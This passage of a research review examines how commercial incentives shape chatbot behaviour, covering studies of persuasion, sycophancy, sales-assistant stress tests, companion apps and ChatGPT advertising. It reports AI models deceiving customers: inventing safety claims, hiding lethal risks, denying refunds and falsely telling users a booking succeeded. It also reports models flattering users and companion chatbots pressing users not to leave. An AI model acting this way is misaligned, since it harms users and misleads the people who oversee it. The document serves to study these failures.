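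Many of those extra claims were wrong. The researchers had another model check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the August one. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

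The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. The likelier explanation for the lower accuracy is that models pushed to produce many claims run short of true ones. The inaccuracy would then be an unintended side effect, and a company that measured only persuasion would miss it.

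Most of this evidence also concerns what models could do, because the researchers instructed every persuasive model to change people's minds. They also paid the participants, who talked for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is closer to evidence about products, since OpenAI changed the model for its own purposes. Outsiders can't see what it changed or whether it tested for this effect.

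### Flattery that people come back for

Sycophancy is easier to find in ordinary products, because models flatter users without being told to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported a test of 11 models and two experiments on people. An extended version, published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment.

In one part of the model tests, the researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Across several kinds of requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies were offering to the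 public, and newer models may behave differently.

The experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

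People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 43% and 62% for being in the right and 21% and 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

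These experiments compared flattering replies with critical ones, so part of the gap may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who came away more confident may have been right to. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement, since a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

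Participants still preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live chats they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". A friendly tone did not change how much the replies swayed their judgement, so a company probably couldn't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound more reserved.

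If a company ran an A/B test of these two chatbots, the flattering one would probably win on user ratings and, assuming people did as they said, on retention. The results would leave out the friend who never got an apology, because that friend isn't a user. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a manager rewarded for those results would choose the flattering chatbot. Training on user feedback could then strengthen the flattery, and anyone who proposed a franker chatbot would have to argue for a version that users liked less.

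The experiment asked people whether they wanted to return after one conversation, but didn't track whether they did return or tired of the praise. Studies of products in use, such as those on the farewell messages of companion apps, can better show what keeps people using them. The incentive to flatter also has limits, because a company may decide that a reputation for honest advice is worth more than a slightly higher rating. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

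### Whether labels help

The obvious remedy is to tell people what they are dealing with, and the results depend on what the label tells them.

Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to protect them very little. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who thought the replies came from an AI trusted them less, yet flattery swayed their judgement just as much.

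In the book experiment, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book when they saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning, compared with 61.2% without them. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a fall, but this one was too small to distinguish from chance. Labels could still be useful, since the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, and the researchers tested the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separate group of people. The low detection score is also ambiguous because the survey asked whether participants had noticed "bias", and someone who had seen an honest label might reasonably have answered no.

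Still, more than half of the participants followed advice that they knew might be advertising. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not connect it to the argument they were reading. An advertisement on a search page is separate from the other results, whereas a chatbot's sales pitch is part of everything it writes, including its faint praise for other books. The label did not change the pitch, and some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

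Many people may not see a label in the first place, as *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found in an experiment with 179 people.

About 49% of participants noticed no advertisements in the chatbot's answers, even with a disclosure. The disclosure also made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. When there was no disclosure, participants found answers with advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without them. A company that has to label its advertisements therefore gains if few people notice the label.

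Stating the chatbot's purpose looks more promising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a UK experiment that used the most effective persuasive instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues. The experiment compared a label modelled on the European Union's design for AI-generated content with a statement that the chatbot intended to persuade, and found that the statement reduced persuasion. The warning in the book experiment also mentioned promotion but had little effect. The results may differ because people want to defend their political views, whereas someone browsing for a novel has less reason to resist a suggestion.

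Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that a user could add when a chatbot is instructed to favour sponsored products. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people have to suspect steering before they can try to counter it, and in the book experiment fewer than one in four suspected it without a label.

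Salvi and colleagues propose measures that don't depend on users being vigilant: keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals, restricting the tactics a shopping chatbot may use, and having independent auditors inspect system prompts. In their experiment, an auditor could have found the instruction to persuade by reading a single page, but auditing a company's chatbot this way would require the company to share its system prompt.

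## Experiments on how commercial goals change a model's behaviour

The experiments on books and politics measured how persuasive chatbots affect people. Other experiments test how commercial goals change the chatbot's own behaviour, such as whether it hides a risk or denies a customer a refund when money is at stake. A business can give a model a commercial goal in the system prompt, which affects only that business's customers. A developer can also introduce one by training the model on what users or buyers reward, which affects everyone who uses the model.

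### Instructions to sell

In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models as sales assistants. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each one, the products with the highest profit margins could do the customer the most harm, and the system prompt listed the margins. Petrova and Burden also rated the severity of the possible harm in each scenario from 1 to 5.

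Petrova and Burden ran every scenario at five levels of pressure. The baseline prompt had no commercial goal. The goals in the next three were to help customers find suitable products, to meet sales targets, and to maximise revenue. The extreme prompt said that revenue was the only metric and told the model to leave out caveats that might make a customer hesitate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1, if the model had protected the customer, to 10, if it had fully followed the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

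The table gives the failure rates under extreme pressure. The last column shows how closely harmful behaviour rose with the stakes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Model | Failures, all scenarios | Failures, healthcare | Correlation with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% | 0.48 |
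| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% | 0.29 |

None of the models clearly pushed less hard when a mistake could kill the customer, as a careful salesperson would, and five behaved significantly worse as the stakes rose. The result means little for Claude Opus 4.5, which had almost no harmful behaviour to reduce. The correlations for the other models are based on only 32 scenarios, and the high-stakes ones may have been harder for other reasons, such as needing medical knowledge.

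In one conversation, a customer asked a cleaning-products shop for something strong enough for a filthy bathroom. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its private reasoning that the most expensive product was potentially lethal and that its guidelines forbade promoting harm. The model recommended the product anyway, didn't mention the danger and gave instructions that would have increased it. It then added a fee and a subscription that the customer hadn't asked for. Reasoning this explicit was rare. Among about 500 conversations that scored 5 or more, Petrova and Burden counted five in which the model reasoned that it should refuse and then complied, compared with 124 in which it invented safety claims.

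### How far to trust the failure rates

No real shop would stock that cleaning product, and the simulated customers were used to look for bad behaviour. The failure rates therefore come from a hard test, and real customers probably encounter such failures much less often.

Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the model with the best score, so Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also score 450 conversations from related scenarios. All three judges rated Claude models better than the others, by similar margins. People scored another 100 conversations, and their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.84. These checks matter because models can be poor judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight leading models to compare advertisements in chatbot answers, and even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two answers swapped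 places. Petrova and Burden's checks make biased scoring an unlikely explanation for Claude's result, but they don't rule out that Claude found it easier to deal with customers played by another Claude model.

Some failures occurred with hardly any commercial pressure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to a war zone and deceive their parents about it, even though the baseline prompt told it to put customer safety first. That conversation scored 10. Such cases must have been rare, because the average baseline score was 1.08, but they show that a persistent customer can sometimes get a model to fail even when the seller's prompt doesn't encourage it.

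Petrova and Burden also report that extreme pressure raised harmful behaviour by 504%, which is hard to reconcile with the table. A 504% rise from 1.08 gives an average score of about 6.5. Even if every failure scored 10 and every other conversation scored 6, the highest score below the threshold, the six worst models would average about 7.1. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would then have to average at least 4.6 to bring the overall figure to 6.5, which doesn't fit the paper's description of Claude as safe in every scenario. The 504% may measure something else or be a mistake.

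The number of conversations is also unclear, but each scenario probably ran several times. If each had run once per model, extreme pressure would have produced about 56 failures in 256 conversations, but the paper counts more than 350 failures across all levels. Running the seven healthcare scenarios once each would also give failure rates in multiples of about 14%, which 31% and 54% are not. This doesn't undermine the ranking of the models, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence.

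### Milder pressure

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggested to models acting as travel assistants that they favour certain airlines. The assistant could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at almost twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

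Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time. In another test, where the customer had already chosen a different airline, Claude failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in about 98% of the cases where it brought up the sponsored flight. So although Claude consistently resisted serious harm in Petrova and Burden's scenarios, it does not generally refuse to put the seller first.

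Most models responded at least partly to an instruction to serve the customer, but GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when Wu and colleagues told it to consider only the customer's interests.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open models, which anyone can download. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. In a test where the system prompt promoted payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models mentioned payday loans in all 200 trials and the open models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers initially measured a sponsored-flight rate of only 4.7%, because the model judging the responses used up its word limit on reasoning and never gave a verdict. They found two other hidden errors of this kind, each moving a result by tens of percentage points.

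*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. In its test, KnownLieBench, the model first answered a neutral question about what a customer was owed. The conversation counted only if the model answered correctly, so if it later denied that the customer was owed this, it was unlikely to be making an honest mistake. The system prompt then described pressure to cut costs. In the refund cases, it told the model to avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation", without mentioning lies.

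GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims under this pressure, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in about 53% of conversations. The average for the 18 models was about 24%, and it rose to 69% when the prompt explicitly told them to deceive. Newer models weren't always more honest. Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims in 36–39% of conversations, compared with 9–16% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

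The phrase "by any means" comes close to permission to lie, so the test shows less about the effect of incentives alone than its design suggests. The test also counted some false claims, such as invented fees, that the neutral question hadn't covered. Among 15 models with full records, the average rate falls from 22% to 15% when counting only conversations in which the model never mentioned what the customer was owed. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large for these problems to explain.

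### Models that favour their own developer

A model may also serve its developer's interests when no business has given it instructions. A dark pattern is a design that steers users away from what they intended and towards what benefits the company. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to elicit six such patterns. Two have an obvious commercial use: favouring the developer's own products, and encouraging a false sense of friendship so that users return. The others are sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

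Kran and colleagues wrote prompts to provoke particular behaviours, and on average the models showed the targeted behaviour 48% of the time. False friendship appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations and sycophancy in 13%. These rates therefore don't show how often ordinary users encounter the behaviours. One of the behaviours, producing harmful content, also does little to benefit a company. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, without the system prompts that companies use in their own chatbots.

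Models from the same developer had similar overall rates, at 30–36% for Anthropic's four models, 48–56% for Google's and 48–61% for OpenAI's. Kran and colleagues suggest that these similarities reflect each company's values and policies, although shared training data could also produce them. Rates for individual patterns varied more. Claude 3 Opus encouraged false friendship in 84% of the relevant conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 41%, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour from one model to the next.

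### How user ratings teach flattery and deception

Repeated training on user feedback can make a model flatter users often, even if they only slightly prefer flattery. In an invented example, 10% of a model's answers flatter the user. Users approve of 80% of the flattering answers and 60% of the frank ones, and the developer trains the model to copy the approved answers. About 13% of those are flattering, so the new model flatters slightly more often. Users then rate the new model's answers, and the process repeats. If their tastes don't change, 32% of answers are flattering after five rounds and 66% after ten, even though users approve of most frank answers.

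In practice, developers often use a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a mathematical result showing that, to a first approximation, this method increases flattery when the model's existing answers that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than its other answers. The paper also cites an analysis of existing data in which people tended to prefer answers that endorse the user's view. Developers can offset this by also rewarding accuracy, but only where they can check it.

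Training a model on user ratings can make it deceptive in the same way, because users can rate only what they see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the conversations that the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

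In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

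Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looked at average ratings would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did not distinguish this model from the original.

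Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

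The experiment shows what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions. The models are also old and small, although the problem appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed the milder effect, flattery, in a real product.

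### Training to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models using competition for an audience's preference instead of ratings. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. They instructed the models to stay truthful. A model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

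They then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows results for the second method. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%. Another model, GPT-4o, identified the false content.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
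| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False content usually increased, but it was rare to begin with. The paper's summary reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. It also reports a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which deception rose by only 5.7%. The 188.6% rise in false social media posts was larger, at about 32 more posts in 1,024, but Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training.

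El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, while election disinformation was unchanged on average. They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained model. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so what it had learned from simulated customers also appealed to real people. The test didn't measure whether participants noticed false claims. Real buyers can also return a product or leave a bad review, unlike the simulated ones.

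The nearest test from 2026, KnownLieBench, gave a weaker result. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on customer-service conversations that ended the way the company wanted. The model made false claims in 51% of conversations before training and 50–52% afterwards. Results for the newer Qwen3.5-27B were also inconclusive. The training was brief, and only 10% of the original Llama model's conversations had ended in the company's favour, so it had few successful examples to learn from. Even so, the result counts against the idea that any training for profit will quickly make a model dishonest.

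Developers can also restrict what their customers train models to do. OpenAI's training service rejected the election data that El and Zou submitted to train GPT-4o-mini, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Why some models resist

Models given the same instructions behaved very differently, so a commercial prompt doesn't make harmful behaviour inevitable. Model size doesn't explain the difference, as Wu and colleagues found that larger Claude and Gemini models favoured customers more than smaller ones did, while larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured them less.

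The most likely explanation is how developers train their models to handle conflicts between a business and its customers. Petrova and Burden suggest this explains Claude's result, but they had no access to its training. KnownLieBench reports a small direct test, in which training Llama-3.1-8B on conversations where customers got what they were owed reduced false claims from 51% to 40%. Training can therefore make a model more honest under commercial pressure, although in this test most of the false claims remained.

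Developers have a commercial reason to limit how strongly their models resist sales goals, because the businesses that write system prompts are paying customers and may prefer a model that closes the sale. But this has not prevented progress. Anthropic depends heavily on such customers, yet its model had the lowest failure rate in Petrova and Burden's test.

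## What chatbots and companion apps do in everyday use

In the experiments on sales assistants and booking systems, researchers designed the pressures that models faced. Studies of products on sale can show what customers encounter, though they usually reveal less about why it happens. Some of the clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking.

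### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of real chats, and in more than half of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to respond.

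The researchers then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and sent a prewritten goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, starting afresh each time, and two people classified the replies. The paper's summary describes the 1,200 farewells as real, but the users were simulated.

| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
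|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. Across all six apps the rate was 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned (21%), demanded an answer (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving (16%). In 13%, the chatbot described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm, and in 3% it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies combined tactics.

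De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether these replies came from training, developers' instructions or chance. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive reply may fit the character as written. The apps' revenue sources don't neatly explain the pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but Chai had by far the lowest rate of the three, and Replika, which carried no advertising, had a higher rate than Chai.

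### What one exception can prove

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues predicted before the test that the app would not pressure users. They found no replies that did so in 200 attempts, so the true rate under these test conditions is probably below 1.5%.

This is good evidence that a companion chatbot can let people leave. It is very weak evidence that Flourish's legal form made the difference, because Flourish also focused on mental health, sold no premium extras and offered a single companion instead of many characters. Having a single companion probably doesn't explain the difference alone, since Replika also offers a single supportive companion. Separating the other explanations would require comparing several public benefit corporations with several ordinary companies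 that offer similar products. The audit also doesn't show whether Flourish can keep enough users to compete with the other apps.

### Why people stay and what it costs the company

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments, with 3,458 US adults in total, to test whether the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

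The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 more messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times comes from the difference in messages, which is so large because hardly anyone who got a neutral reply wrote again.

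Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after a reply hinted at something more to say. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which is consistent with quick retorts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.

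A second experiment, with a nationally representative sample, compared the hint with a neutral reply. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so the user doesn't need to have formed a bond with the chatbot. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had replied to a manipulative message. Of these people, 75% repeated that they wanted to go, and many were polite about it.

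In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange on a fictional app. They rated from 0 to 100 whether they would want to quit the app, whether they would criticise it to others and whether the company should be liable. The table combines these ratings with the behaviour measured in the first experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit | Bad word of mouth | Company liable |
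|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Hint of something more | 3.6 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Physical restraint | 1.6 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Chatbot needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

Restraint and neediness significantly increased all three negative effects, but the hint, which kept people longest, increased none of them significantly. A company that tracked both use and complaints would therefore have good reason to drop the clingy replies and keep the hint. Families have already sued over companion apps, but the threat of liability may do little to discourage a tactic that users barely resent.

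The third experiment may understate the hint's negative effects. Its neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", is curt enough to annoy some people, which makes the hint look better by comparison. None of the experiments measured retention. A user who stays an extra 80 seconds today may be more or less likely to come back next month, and only the companies have the data to find out.

### Heavy use and wellbeing

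General-purpose chatbots also attract people who want company. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers on such use. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in over 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. It focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had ranked among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature at least once.

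Most power users rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. Power users were slightly more likely to do so, and were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Because people chose whether to answer, the survey may not represent all voice users, let alone all ChatGPT users.

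*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second part, a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

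Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less with other people. The relationship was modest. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounted statistically for about 5% of the variation in that change.

This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers never assigned anyone to heavy use. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting levels, which makes starting differences a less likely explanation, but they couldn't adjust for what happened during the month. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers also first measured dependence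 and compulsive use after a week of chatting, so they missed any earlier change. Participants on average became a little less lonely and socialised a little less, but because no group went without a chatbot, holidays or the season could have produced both changes.

The random assignment does support the commercially relevant conclusion that a chatbot's design can increase its use. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. But the engaging voice did not clearly leave people worse off. When Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, both voices had somewhat better results than text. That comparison is hard to interpret because the voices changed how long people talked.

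*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tests the effect of design more directly, in a month-long experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood slightly, by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit faded over repeated sessions. It had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. These results are evidence against the idea that a warm chatbot harms the average user within a month. They are weaker evidence about the small group of users who, as Phang and colleagues found, routinely have emotional conversations.

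### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026), so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the others. These figures can't be added together because some people belong to more than one category.

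To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, reviewed them with outside mental health experts and measured how often real conversations matched. Catching most genuine cases means accepting some false alarms, and when a condition is rare, even a low false alarm rate can account for a large share of the people flagged. Suppose 0.05% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it will flag about 0.07% of all users, and more than four in ten of those will be false alarms. A system that missed most genuine cases could produce the same total. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, and warned that the estimates might change materially.

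The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any population this large includes many people who are unwell. They matter for safety oversight because they indicate how many people a small flaw in the model's behaviour could affect. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

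OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Until then, a model could pass those tests without anyone checking whether it encouraged unhealthy attachment.

Companies can also test whether a safety change makes a product less appealing to users. OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. That made the change easy to adopt, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if users preferred the less safe version.

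### How advertising entered ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" and its combination with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to The Hacker News. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in the US for adults using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would still have no advertisements.

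OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements must be labelled, kept separate from the answer and have no influence on it. OpenAI promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it. During the test, it would show no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. According to Babel's *OpenAI почала тестувати рекламу в ChatGPT*, free users could refuse advertisements but would then get fewer messages a day.

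These rules would exclude the design in the sponsored-book experiment, where the sales pitch was part of the chatbot's advice, but they don't remove the incentive to keep people talking. The business has also moved towards payment for results. OpenAI began letting advertisers bid for clicks in May, and by the end of August most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By then, annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion.

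OpenAI matches advertisements to the current conversation and may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings. It plans to let businesses interact with users "in more native ways". Advertisements that look more like ordinary conversation will be harder to keep visibly separate from the answer. In October the company described controls to keep advertisements away from prompts from emotionally vulnerable users, Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. By the end of that month advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

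There is little public evidence of how this affects users. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people dismissed the ads. In August the company said its measures of trust remained strong. It gave no figures either time. A low dismissal rate could mean that people find the ads useful or that they ignore them.

Research on chatbot advertising from outside OpenAI mostly concerns people's attitudes or simulated chatbots. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes a survey of 48 people, taken before ChatGPT had advertisements. In the survey, 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The sample is very small, and people often tolerate in practice what they reject in a survey. The sponsored-flight tests in *Just Ask for a Table* used system prompts that favoured a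 sponsor, whereas OpenAI says advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers.

### Agents that shop

An AI agent that buys things raises a harder version of the same problem, because it may choose the product as well as describe it. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work in the background and can make suggestions without being asked. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for things, at first for some US subscribers. The user sees the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects that people will eventually let agents buy within limits they set in advance, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. Dots can also make approved purchases with cards that users have saved on shops' websites, as Tom's Guide noted in *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting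 it loose*.

Meta's agent, Muse, uses a similar approval step. Muse has more than 10 million users, and shopping is becoming one of its main uses, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. The market is still small, and DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security.

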